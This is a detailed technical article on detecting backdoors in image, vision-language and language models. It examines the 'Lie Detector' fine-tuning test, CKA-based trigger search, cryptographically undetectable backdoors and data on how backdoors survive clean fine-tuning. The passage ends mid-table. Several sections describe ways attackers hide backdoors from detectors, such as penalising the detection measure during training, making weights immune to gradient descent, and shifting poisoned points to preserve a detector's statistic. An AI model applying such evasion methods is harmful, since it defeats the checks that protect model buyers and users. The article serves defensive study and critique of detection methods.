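For α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, a CIFAR-10 detector would need at least 10^3697 training images, while the real dataset has 50,000. For Adult, a table of census records, the minimum is about a billion. The minimum drops to the tens only for very small tables such as Iris, which contains flower measurements.

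A second theorem shows that detection is possible when the alphabet is very small. If only ten different examples can occur and 10% of the data are poisoned, about 27,000 training examples are enough to keep the risk below 0.1 (again with β = 0.001). The detector checks whether each example occurs as often as P₀ predicts. This requires the training set, so the theorem does not help a buyer who has only the weights.

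The impossibility result shows only that every detector fails for some combination of data and attack, so a detector could still work well against the attacks people actually use. The attack in the proof also needn't affect the model, since the definition requires only that the poisoned data come from a different distribution. Pichler and colleagues do give a toy example of an effective attack, in which the attacker knows which statistic the detector will compute and shifts the poisoned points to keep that statistic unchanged.

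They conclude that a detector must be "adversary-aware", meaning that its design relies on stated or unstated assumptions about the attacker's strategy or the clean data. They add that detection can still work in specific scenarios.

### Backdoors protected by cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a much more capable attacker, the company that trains the model. Its dishonest training procedure produces a secret key along with the model, and anyone with the key can change any input slightly so that the model assigns it to the opposite class. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the dishonest models from honest ones noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

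Their first construction works for any training procedure, against a detector that can query the model but can't look inside it. It treats one part of the input as a message and another as a digital signature. A component added to the model checks the signature and changes the output if the signature is valid. Forging a signature without the key is computationally infeasible, so the detector has almost no chance of finding a query that sets off the backdoor. The construction assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. A buyer who has the weights may still be able to find the added component.

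Two further constructions hide the backdoor from a detector that has both the weights and the training data. They apply to networks with one hidden layer of random weights, and the attacker changes only the random numbers used in the honest training procedure. For a network with cosine units, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption that also underlies encryption designed to resist quantum computers. For a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few variables in noisy data, a problem called sparse PCA.

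In the cosine network the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the key to the input. The same key works for every input, so it is a universal pattern like the ones that trigger inversion searches for. Goldwasser and colleagues nevertheless give four differences between their backdoors and natural adversarial examples:

- An attacker can plant the backdoor even if the honest training procedure guarantees a model without adversarial examples.
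- Anyone may be able to exploit a natural adversarial example, whereas the backdoor requires the secret key.
- Proof that the company followed the prescribed training procedure doesn't rule out the backdoor, because the company may have tampered with the random numbers.
- The backdoor needs a much smaller change. For inputs with d numbers, its size is about d^ε for a small ε, compared with about √d for natural examples. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, √d is about 55 and d^0.1 about 2, ignoring constant factors.

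The second difference is doubtful for the cosine network. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. A trigger search on such a model might therefore succeed without revealing anything about the backdoor.

Bogdanov and colleagues also construct a backdoor that remains hidden from detectors with unlimited computing power. It works in deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, with some restrictions on the other layers. The key lets its owner change an input substantially while barely changing the output, rather than force a particular class. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but no efficient algorithm can find them. The dishonest trainer chooses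 the key first and then draws a matrix to match, which has almost the same distribution as one drawn honestly. This is close to the watermark case, because the model itself contains almost no evidence of tampering and the dishonest trainer differs from an honest one in knowing the key.

These proofs don't carry over directly to modern trained networks, because trained weights follow an unknown distribution. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach of Goldwasser and colleagues to such networks, but only conjectures that no practical test would detect the backdoor. One reason it gives is that ordinary training leaves patterns in the weights that resemble the planted one, so a detector would have many false positives.

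### Backdoors installed by ordinary poisoning

Most published backdoors come from poisoned data and normal training, which the cryptographic proofs don't cover. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves think poisoning would probably be detectable, since existing defences can find its traces.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more general reason. It applies when the training labels are the model's only source of information about the rule that decides which inputs count as triggered. If training on such data produces a model that responds to new triggered inputs and ignores others, that model is a working classifier for the rule, so the training procedure has learned the rule from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. The argument also implies that poisoning can't install a rule that no efficient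 algorithm can learn from examples.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. One rule required the number in a secret position to be at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both accuracies stayed at about 50%, no better than chance.

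This removes a theoretical barrier but doesn't provide a detector. The defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, and Kaneko notes that reconstructing the rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. In one experiment the defender found examples by trigger inversion instead, which worked fairly well for triggers that required up to eight separate strings and mostly failed at ten. Even there, the defender already knew which output the attacker wanted. A reconstructed rule also doesn't show who, if anyone, planted it. In the watermark case, the defender would learn from both models that the watermark means "truck".

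*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives direct evidence that ordinary poisoning leaves traces. Its method compares a suspect language model's weights with those of the trusted model it was fine-tuned from, and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. After a correction for the usual effects of clean fine-tuning, the top-ranked token belonged to the planted trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. Khilar also tested an attacker who penalises this measure for the trigger during training, using two triggers and four penalty strengths. The method failed on all eight models, and their backdoors still worked every time. The method is therefore adversary-aware in Pichler and colleagues' sense, and it fails when the attacker breaks its assumptions.

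### What a fine-tuning test must assume

*Lie Detector* (2025) justifies its test on the grounds that fine-tuning on clean data weakens backdoors, so that a large fall in ASR indicates a planted trigger. This conclusion also requires a premise about natural triggers. If planted and natural triggers both lost 40 percentage points, the fall would reveal nothing about where a trigger came from. The full assumption is that, for the attacks and the fine-tuning procedure in question, there is a threshold τ such that

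ASR before − ASR after > τ for planted triggers, and ≤ τ for natural ones

Fine-tuning on clean data plausibly weakens a planted trigger more than a natural one. Clean data contain no examples of the planted trigger, so fine-tuning on them doesn't reinforce the model's response to it. A natural trigger relies on features the model learned from ordinary data, which further training on similar data should reinforce.

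The watermark case shows how this reasoning can fail. If the buyer fine-tunes on truck photographs without the watermark, the response may fade in both models, and the honest company's model will look backdoored. If the buyer's photographs come from the same dealer, the response will probably survive in both, and the planted trigger will pass as natural. The dealer's photographs contain the trigger, so they aren't strictly clean, but the buyer can't know that. The test measures whether the fine-tuning data support the model's response to the pattern, which is only indirect evidence of who created it.

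An attacker who controls the weights can also break the assumption deliberately. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any neural network can be converted into a slightly deeper one that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent. A trigger in such a network would keep its full ASR, though the buyer might become suspicious when fine-tuning left every weight unchanged. It is not known whether backdoors that are hidden even from someone with the weights can be made equally persistent. The assumption is therefore most plausible for attackers who poison the data and train in the usual way, and even for them it has to be tested experimentally.

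## The fine-tuning sensitivity test, step by step

*Lie Detector* deals with roughly this kind of attacker. Xuan Wang, Siyuan Liang and colleagues posted it as a preprint in March 2025 and published it at the NeurIPS conference later that year. (Xuan Wang is not the Wang of Neural Cleanse.) They imagine an institution that lacks the data or computing power to train a model, so it pays two independent companies to each train one for the same task. The companies are "semi-honest", a term from cryptography that here means they follow the agreed training procedure, though either may have poisoned the data. The attacker doesn't know how the institution will test the models, which rules out triggers designed to survive the test.

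The institution searches for a pattern to which the two models react differently, then applies the fine-tuning test to both.

RTTD, the method in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, also compares providers, but without fine-tuning. The client repeats short stretches of training on several servers and measures the distances between the resulting models. Honest servers produce similar models, so a dishonest one stands out, even with only three servers. With only two models, a disagreement could be due to either company or neither, so the institution needs a further test. Fine-tuning both models takes computing power, which the institution is short of, but much less than training from scratch.

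### Comparing internal representations

The two models may have different architectures, so the institution can't compare them neuron by neuron. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares which images each model represents as similar.

To compute it, one runs n images through both models and records the activations in one layer. A matrix K holds the dot product of the first model's activations for every pair of images, which is large if the model represents the two images alike. A matrix L does the same for the second model. Both matrices are n by n, however many neurons the models have. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives the formulas:

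HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and H centres the data by subtracting the average activation. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, is large if pairs of images that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. The division scales the result to between 0 and 1. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices.

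To see what CKA measures, suppose the layer has a single neuron, and the four images are a stop sign in sunshine, a stop sign in rain, a speed-limit sign in sunshine and a speed-limit sign in rain. One model's activations are 1, 1, −1, −1, and another's are −3, −3, 3, 3. Both models separate stop signs from speed-limit signs, and their CKA is 1 even though their activations differ in sign and size. A third model responds to the weather, with activations 1, −1, 1, −1. Its CKA with either of the others is 0.

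Adding 10 to all four of a model's activations changes nothing, because the centring subtracts it again. So if a trigger merely shifted every image's representation by the same amount, CKA would not register it. CKA falls only if the trigger also changes how the images relate to one another, for instance by making the model represent a stop sign and a speed-limit sign almost identically. (The formula in the Lie Detector preprint shows no centring, but the matrices in it may already be centred.)

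CKA suits this setting because the two companies will start training from different random numbers. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, earlier work found that CKA correctly matches corresponding layers in networks that differ only in these starting numbers, while several other common measures don't.

Xuan Wang and colleagues expect a backdoor to lower the CKA between two models, since a backdoored model has learned both the ordinary task and the attacker's. They report these values for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, and CLIP, a model that matches images with captions:

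| Block of layers | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, backdoored | CLIP, clean | CLIP, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.945 | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| 2 | 0.936 | 0.768 | 0.853 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.810 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.872 | 0.427 | 0.795 | 0.314 |

The gap is widest in the fourth block, so the method computes CKA there. These are single values without a measure of spread, and they don't show how often a clean pair of models would score as low as a backdoored pair.

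The clean values may also be too high. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) shows that CKA between unrelated random representations can approach 1 when each representation has many more dimensions than there are images. This bias comes from the diagonal of each matrix, where each image is compared with itself, and a corrected version of CKA removes it. For n images and d independent random activations, the uncorrected value is about d/(d + n). A common version of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 8,192 activations in its fourth block. With 1,000 images, two unrelated sets of random activations of that size would have a CKA of about 0.89, slightly above the 0.872 in the table. The bias is smaller in trained networks because their activations are strongly correlated, but it still makes 0.872 weaker evidence of similarity than it looks. A bias towards 1 can't explain the low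 values for backdoored models.

The preprint also includes a "Theorem 1", which states that the CKA between two models trained on the same data strongly correlates with how well they agree on tasks. This is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), which the preprint cites. Similarity between models correlated with similar task performance on single-domain datasets, but the correlation varied widely on multi-domain datasets and was consistently low on specialised ones.

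The trigger search relies on a weaker claim than this theorem, that a planted trigger disturbs the representations in one model and not in the other. The values in the table support that claim directly. However, the mixed evidence suggests that two clean models can also differ, by an amount that depends on the images, so a search for differences may find those instead of a trigger.

### Searching for a pattern that divides the models

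Like Neural Cleanse, the search uses a mask m and a pattern p to turn each image x into a stamped image x', and adjusts both to

minimise α·L_CKA + β·L_OD + λ(|m| + |p|), where L_CKA = 1 − CKA

The weights α, β and λ set how much each part counts. The output-distribution loss L_OD measures how well the pattern forces the attacker's output, averaged over about 1,000 clean images. For a classifier it uses cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives a class low probability. For CLIP it compares the representations of images, and for a model that writes text it adds up the loss over the words of the attacker's target text. The last part penalises the size of both the mask and the pattern's pixel values, whereas Neural Cleanse penalises only the mask. If black is 0 and white is 1, this gives dark patterns a small advantage.

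The formula contradicts its explanation. Xuan Wang and colleagues write that they maximise L_CKA to bring out differences between the models, but they add L_CKA to a sum that they minimise. Suppose two patterns are equally small and force the output equally well, but the models' CKA is 0.427 on images with the first pattern and 0.872 on images with the second. L_CKA is then 0.573 for the first pattern and 0.128 for the second. Minimising the sum with a positive α selects the second pattern, on which the models agree, although the purpose was to find the one on which they differ.

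The output loss for classifiers has a similar problem. It carries a minus sign, so minimising it drives the prediction away from the class in the formula, although the text describes this class as the attacker's target. The minus sign would make sense if the formula meant the image's correct class. With both signs changed to fit the explanation, the search for a target class t becomes

minimise α·CKA + β·loss(f(x'), t) + λ(|m| + |p|)

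These are probably slips in the writing and not in the experiments, but anyone who implemented the printed formula would build a different detector.

The corrected comparison has an advantage over searching one model alone. Tao and colleagues found that many natural triggers carry over to other models trained on the same data. If both companies' models respond similarly to such a pattern, their CKA on the stamped images stays high, and the pattern scores worse than one that affects a single model. The search therefore tends to miss natural triggers that come from the data, though it can still find those peculiar to one model.

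According to the preprint, the institution can set aside pairs in which both models are clean after the search and keep those in which at least one has a backdoor. The description of the search gives no threshold for this decision.

### Fine-tuning both models

The institution now takes 10% of its clean data and trains both models further on it, using the same kind of training as before. For CIFAR-10, 10% of the training set would be 5,000 images. It then measures the candidate trigger's ASR in each model before and after, writing f for the original model and f' for the fine-tuned one. The rule is

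model f is backdoored if and only if ASR(f) − ASR(f') > 0.2

The text describes this as a fall of "more than 20%", but the formula subtracts one rate from the other, so the threshold is 20 percentage points. A fall from 0.90 to 0.71 is 21% of the original rate but only 19 points, so the model passes. A candidate with an ASR of 0.2 or less can therefore never lead to a positive result.

Here are four invented cases. Each row is a different model.

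| Candidate trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Fall | Verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planted trigger | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.55 | backdoored | yes |
| Stable natural trigger | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.05 | clean | yes |
| Persistent planted trigger | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | clean | no, a missed backdoor |
| Fragile natural trigger | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 | backdoored | no, a false positive |

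With the threshold raised to 0.3, the test would no longer flag the fragile natural trigger but would still flag the ordinary planted one. But no threshold classifies all four triggers correctly, because the persistent planted trigger loses less than either natural trigger. A threshold low enough to flag it would also flag both clean models.

The missed backdoor is the most dangerous of the four. Its pattern still controls 97% of the model's predictions after fine-tuning, which is why the rule classifies the model as clean. A buyer who took "clean" to mean "safe to use" would be badly misled. The stable natural trigger, which the rule handles correctly, also still works on 78% of images.

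Results close to the threshold also depend on how many images the institution uses to measure the ASR. For the fragile natural trigger, the standard error of the fall in ASR is about 0.02 with 1,000 images, treating the two measurements as independent. With 100 images it is about 0.07, and a second sample could easily put the fall on the other side of the threshold.

How far the ASR falls also depends on the fine-tuning settings. A higher learning rate or more passes through the data will change the weights more, and may weaken natural triggers along with planted ones. The preprint's description of the test doesn't include either setting or a reason for choosing 0.2.

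### The argument behind the rule

With the threshold at 20 points, the assumption behind a fine-tuning test splits into two premises:

1. Clean fine-tuning weakens planted triggers, lowering their ASR by more than 20 points.
2. Clean fine-tuning leaves other patterns largely intact, lowering their ASR by at most 20 points.

Therefore, a candidate trigger was planted if and only if its ASR falls by more than 20 points.

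Each premise, if true, rules out a different error. If planted triggers always weaken, a candidate that stays strong can't be planted, and the institution can safely clear the model. The persistent planted trigger in the table violates this premise and causes a missed backdoor. If other patterns never weaken much, the institution can safely accuse the company when a candidate weakens a lot, because that candidate must be planted. The fragile natural trigger violates this second premise and causes a false positive.

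*Lie Detector* states only the premise about planted triggers, and that premise justifies clearing a model. Flagging a model as backdoored relies on a second, unstated premise about other patterns, so the false-positive rate depends on whether that premise holds.

The test also bases its verdict about a model on a conclusion about a pattern. This works on a backdoored model only if the search has found something that activates the backdoor. Xu and colleagues' example of the aeroplane wings shows how this can fail. If the search returns wings from a backdoored model, and fine-tuning leaves the response to wings intact, both premises hold but the institution still clears the model. Since the test checks only the candidates that the search supplies, it can remove false positives but can't recover a backdoor that the search missed.

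The candidate may also differ from the planted trigger even when the search succeeds. ISSBA, one of the attacks in the experiments, gives every image its own faint trigger. A search for one fixed mask and pattern can't reproduce these triggers, so any pattern it finds must set off the backdoor in some other way. For the test to work, the premise about planted triggers must then hold for this substitute too.

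### If both companies plant the same trigger

The two companies could conspire, but they could also end up with the same trigger by accident, for example if both downloaded the same poisoned public dataset or started from the same backdoored base model.

The fine-tuning test itself would still work here, because it examines each model separately. Given the right candidate, it would measure a fall in both models and flag both. Finding that candidate is the difficulty, because two models with the same backdoor presumably represent the stamped images in similar ways, so their CKA stays high and the corrected search is less likely to select the trigger.

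As an invented example, suppose the planted trigger that the models share has a loss of 0.05 and a CKA of 0.85, while a natural trigger of the same size, peculiar to one model, has a loss of 0.20 and a CKA of 0.45. With α = β = 1, the planted trigger scores 0.90 and the natural one 0.65, so the search returns the natural one, which has the lower score. If fine-tuning leaves it intact, the institution clears two backdoored models. With α = 0.1, the scores are 0.135 and 0.245, and the search returns the planted trigger. The CKA term as printed in the preprint would help here, because it favours patterns on which the models agree.

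The search ignores whatever the models have in common. This usefully excludes shared natural triggers, but it also means the search misses a planted trigger that the models share. RTTD avoids this problem by assuming that its servers don't collude and that the malicious ones don't use identical backdoors. In its main experiment, half the servers were malicious, but each planted a different backdoor. *Lie Detector* needs a similar assumption, which the word "independent" only partly implies. The problem doesn't arise if the companies plant different triggers, since each trigger then affects only one of the models.

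### Reported results

The preprint's main experiments use 20 clean and 20 backdoored ResNet-18 models for each attack, and 10 of each for CLIP and for LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images. Attackers poisoned 10% of the training data unless stated otherwise. The scores for Lie Detector, in percent, were:

| Model | Dataset | Attacks | DSR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | BadNets, Blended, ISSBA | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
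| ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet | BadNets, Blended, ISSBA | 100, 100, 97.5 | 0, 0, 5 |
| CLIP | Caltech101 | BadNets, Blended, BadCLIP | 100, 97.5, 95 | 0, 0, 5 |
| CLIP | ImageNet | BadNets, Blended, BadCLIP | 95, 92.5, 90 | 0, 0, 5 |
| LLaVA | COCO | TrojanVLM, Shadowcast | 95, 92.5 | 5, 0 |
| LLaVA | Flickr30k | TrojanVLM, Shadowcast | 90, 90 | 10, 5 |

DSR, the detection success rate, is nominally the share of backdoored models that the method catches. *Lie Detector* has a high DSR in all sixteen settings and an FPR of zero in ten of them. Its strongest competitor on CLIP and LLaVA was SEER, a detector for models that handle both images and text. On LLaVA, SEER had a DSR of 80% to 85% and an FPR of 5% to 15%. SEER's results make it hard to accept the claim that *Lie Detector* is the first method to detect backdoors effectively in multimodal language models, though it did improve on SEER.

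The published abstract reports average gains over the best earlier methods of 4.4 points for supervised learning, 1.7 for self-supervised learning and 10.6 for models that generate text. The preprint's abstract reported 5.4, 1.6 and 11.9. Averaging the DSRs in the preprint's tables gives a lead over SEER of 1.7 points on CLIP and 10.6 on LLaVA. These match the published figures, so those results probably didn't change between versions, though the figure for supervised learning did.

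An ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes, gives the most direct evidence about fine-tuning. Xuan Wang and colleagues ran the trigger search alone and then the whole method:

| Model | Attack | DSR, either way | FPR, search alone | FPR, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Blended | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| VGG16 | Blended | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| CLIP | BadEncoder | 100% | 20% | 0% |
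| CoCoOp (a variant of CLIP) | BadEncoder | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| LLaVA | Shadowcast | 90% | 20% | 0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Shadowcast | 90% | 30% | 0% |

Fine-tuning cleared every clean model that the search had wrongly flagged. It apparently cleared no backdoored models, since the DSR did not change. If each setting had ten clean models, all 12 false positives among the 60 clean models disappeared. This is a good result for a simple test, and it is what we would expect if both premises held for these models.

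The ablation's zero FPRs don't carry over to the main experiments, where the full method has an FPR of 5% or 10% in six settings. Five of those six involve ISSBA, BadCLIP or TrojanVLM, which the ablation doesn't include. So the ablation may have left out the harder cases, though there are so few clean models that a single false alarm can raise the FPR from 0% to 5% or 10%.

It is surprising that the FPR varies with the attack, since clean models have not been attacked. Lie Detector's FPR could vary if the experimenters paired each clean model with a backdoored one, because its search uses both. But Neural Cleanse examines one model at a time, and its FPR on clean CIFAR-10 models is 10% in the BadNets row, 25% in the Blended row and 30% in the ISSBA row. ABS also needs only one model, and its FPRs in those rows are 5%, 15% and 40%. Each attack may have had its own set of clean models or its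 own detector settings. By comparison, Xu and colleagues found no false positives when they ran Neural Cleanse on 50 clean CIFAR-10 models.

### Rates that don't match the number of models

Some of the percentages are impossible for the stated numbers of models. If DSR is the share of 20 backdoored models that a method catches, it can only be a multiple of 5%, so it can't be 97.5%.

DSR might instead be overall accuracy, the share of correct verdicts on all 40 models. This fits the ISSBA result on TinyImageNet, where one false positive among 20 clean models and no missed backdoors would give 39 correct verdicts out of 40, or 97.5%. It doesn't fit Neural Cleanse's result for the Blended attack on CIFAR-10. With an FPR of 25%, the method classified 15 of the 20 clean models correctly, so its accuracy is at least 37.5%, but the table gives a DSR of 30%. The ablation doesn't fit either, because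 a detector with an FPR of 20% can't have perfect accuracy. Either the preprint uses DSR in more than one sense or some of the figures are wrong.

The results for CLIP and LLaVA are also hard to reconcile. With ten clean models, the FPR should be a multiple of 10%, but the table contains 5%, 15% and 35%. These rates could come from twenty clean models or from two rounds with ten. Neither explains one competing method's DSR of 87.0%, which requires at least 100 models and may be a misprint for 87.5%. The preprint's cross-reference to its evaluation metrics is broken.

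There are other discrepancies. In a comparison of six architectures, the text gives a DSR of 100% for all of them, but the table lists 90% for CLIP and LLaVA and 80% for MiniGPT-4. The same table lists a DSR of 90% and an FPR of 0% for CLIP against BadCLIP on Caltech101, while the main results list 95% and 5% for what looks like the same experiment. The general finding that the method did well still holds, but differences of 5 points between methods are too small to rely on.

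None of the preprint's five tables gives an ASR before or after fine-tuning, for clean or backdoored models, which is a more serious omission for judging the fine-tuning test. Planted triggers might have lost 60 points and natural ones 3, well clear of the threshold on both sides, or they might have lost 22 and 18, in which case a slightly different learning rate would change many of the verdicts. The candidates in the wrongly flagged clean models might even have had an ASR below 20% from the start. The rule would then have cleared those models whatever fine-tuning did to the candidates, and the ablation would provide no evidence that natural triggers survive fine-tuning.

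## Whether clean fine-tuning weakens a planted trigger

*Lie Detector* assumes that a model's response to a planted trigger fades during clean fine-tuning, even though the trigger never appears in the fine-tuning data. Other researchers have measured attack success rates before and after fine-tuning for many attacks, and found effects ranging from almost complete removal of the backdoor to none. A model small enough to work out by hand shows how fine-tuning can leave the response to the trigger unchanged.

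### A toy model

Take a logistic classifier that sorts images into class 0 and class 1, where class 1 is the attacker's target. It computes the score

s = w·x + v·t

Here x describes the image, and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The model predicts class 1 if s is positive, and it estimates the probability of class 1 as σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For an image whose correct class is y, the usual cross-entropy loss has these gradients:

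gradient for w = (σ(s) − y)·x

gradient for v = (σ(s) − y)·t

Training moves each weight a small step against its gradient. In clean data t is always 0, so the gradient for v is 0 however many mistakes the model makes. This means v changes only through weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies v by 1 − 0.01 × 0.0005 = 0.999995, so v shrinks by about 0.5% over 1,000 steps.

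An adversarial perturbation changes x, so it acts through w, which fine-tuning does change. Suppose x has two features. The first, x₁, is +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 0. The second, x₂, tended to match the class in the original training data, so the model relies on it too, but in the fine-tuning data it is +1 or −1 at random. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, w goes from (4, 3) to about (4.70, 2.28), while v goes from 10 to about 9.95.

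The table compares the planted trigger with an adversarial perturbation that adds 2.5 to x₂. Where a cell has two scores, the first is for class-0 images with x₂ = −1 and the second is for those with x₂ = +1.

| Pattern | Scores before | Scores after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7.0, −1.0 | −7.0, −2.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Planted trigger | 3.0, 9.0 | 3.0, 7.5 | 100% | 100% |
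| Adversarial perturbation | 0.5, 6.5 | −1.3, 3.3 | 100% | 50% |

A rule that flags a pattern as a backdoor when its ASR falls by more than 20 points would clear the planted trigger and flag the adversarial perturbation. (A change of 2.5 is large for features of size 1, but a perturbation to a real image can be spread over thousands of pixels.) The outcome also depends on the fine-tuning data. If x₂ always matched the class in that data, w would hardly change, both patterns would still work, and the rule would clear both.

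*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction. Without weight decay, the toy model's loss on clean data is flat along v, so the theorem doesn't apply. With weight decay it does apply, but at this learning rate v would take about 200,000 steps to fall to 37% of its original value.

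### What real networks add

A trigger such as a white square consists of ordinary pixels. A real network has no separate input for them and processes them with the same weights that it uses for everything else. Clean fine-tuning changes those weights and may weaken the trigger as a side effect.

How much clean fine-tuning weakens a planted trigger depends on two gradients, one for the loss on clean images and one for the loss on images stamped with the trigger. If they are at right angles, a small step that improves the model on clean images leaves its response to the trigger almost unchanged. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that found this to be a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. Real networks may therefore resemble the toy model more than we would expect from their shared weights.

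Many image classifiers also contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract an average from each activation and divide by a standard deviation. The layer estimates both numbers from the training images and updates the estimates during fine-tuning, even where the gradient is zero. Suppose t passes through such a layer and 10% of the original training images had the trigger. The average of t is then 0.1 and its standard deviation 0.3, so the layer turns t = 1 into (1 − 0.1)/0.3 = 3. During clean fine-tuning, both estimates shrink towards 0. The layer adds a small constant to the variance, commonly 0.00001, to avoid dividing by zero, so t = 1 would eventually become about 316, making the trigger about a hundred times stronger. In a real network, each activation mixes the trigger with ordinary features, so the effect should be far smaller and could go in either direction.

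The learning rate matters too. If the two gradients are at right angles, small steps barely change the response to the trigger, but large steps can still change it.

### Ten attacks under the same fine-tuning

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers with ten attacks, each poisoning 10% of the training data. They then fine-tuned each model on clean images for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.01. With 5% of the clean training data, this takes about 1,000 steps, as in the toy model. They also tried 1% and 10% of the data.

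| Attack | ASR before | After, 1% of data | After, 5% of data | After, 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target class | 93.8% | 6.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| BadNets, a different target for each class | 74.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Blended (a faint overlay) | 97.7% | 88.0% | 82.2% | 77.2% |
| Input-aware (a different trigger for each image) | 98.4% | 69.5% | 65.9% | 10.4% |
| Clean-label | 99.9% | 11.6% | 10.8% | 5.7% |
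| Low-frequency | 99.1% | 98.9% | 93.9% | 69.2% |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 97.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| SSBA (another name for ISSBA) | 97.1% | 94.9% | 90.0% | 65.3% |
| Trojan | 100.0% | 99.7% | 35.5% | 99.6% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 98.9% | 9.8% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

The premise holds very well for BadNets, the clean-label attack, SIG and WaNet, but fails for some of the others. Even if a detector recovered the planted trigger exactly, the 20-point threshold would miss Blended, low-frequency, SSBA and Trojan after fine-tuning on 1% of the data, and Blended, low-frequency and SSBA after fine-tuning on 5%. With 10%, the share that *Lie Detector* uses, it would miss only Trojan, though it would barely catch Blended, whose ASR falls by 20.5 points.

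The Trojan backdoor mostly disappears with 5% of the data but survives almost intact with 10%, which is hard to explain. Results may vary a lot between runs, and if so, a single fall in ASR is an unreliable basis for a verdict.

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, fine-tuning on 5% of the data lowered the attack success rate by less than 20 percentage points for four of eight attacks. The rate fell from 97.6% to 87.2% for Blended and from 97.7% to 92.1% for SSBA.

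To find out why, Zhu and colleagues examined the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a model with the Blended backdoor. Fine-tuning barely changed the size of their weights. The neurons that reacted most strongly to the trigger tended to have the largest weights, but their gradients were no larger than those of other neurons. Zhu and colleagues think this happens because the model already classifies the clean images well. The toy model behaves the same way because both of its gradients contain the error σ(s) − y, which is close to zero when the model is confident and correct.

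A shortage of clean data only partly explains why backdoors survive fine-tuning. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), the attack success rate stayed high after fine-tuning on all the available clean images for most of the four attacks tested, with BadNets the exception. The paper describes the models as trapped in a "backdoor region", where the loss is low on both clean images and images stamped with the trigger.

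Other kinds of fine-tuning can weaken the trigger. Zhu and colleagues' method computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which produces larger changes in the neurons tied to the backdoor. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 data, it brought the attack success rate below 5% for all ten attacks. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) similarly proposes that a backdoored model has a less smooth loss surface than a clean one and that smoothing it removes the backdoor.

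### Why some experiments find that fine-tuning works

The title of *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict these results. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models were learning during fine-tuning.

Sha and colleagues had their clearest successes when they adapted models to a new task. They fine-tuned a backdoored image encoder (a network that turns images into features for other models) for a different dataset, and its attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.8% to 12.7% in a single epoch. They also adapted a BadNets model trained on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset to CIFAR-10, and its ASR fell from 94.5% to 22.1% over 100 epochs. A model makes many errors on a new task, so its weights have to change a lot.

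An institution that runs the *Lie Detector* test fine-tunes each model on the task it already performs. When Sha and colleagues did this, ordinary fine-tuning often failed. To remove the backdoors they had to vary the learning rate, repeatedly raising it to 0.1 and lowering it again. The results for Blended on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training data poisoned, show how much the settings matter:

| Experiment | Learning rate | Share of clean data | ASR before | ASR after |
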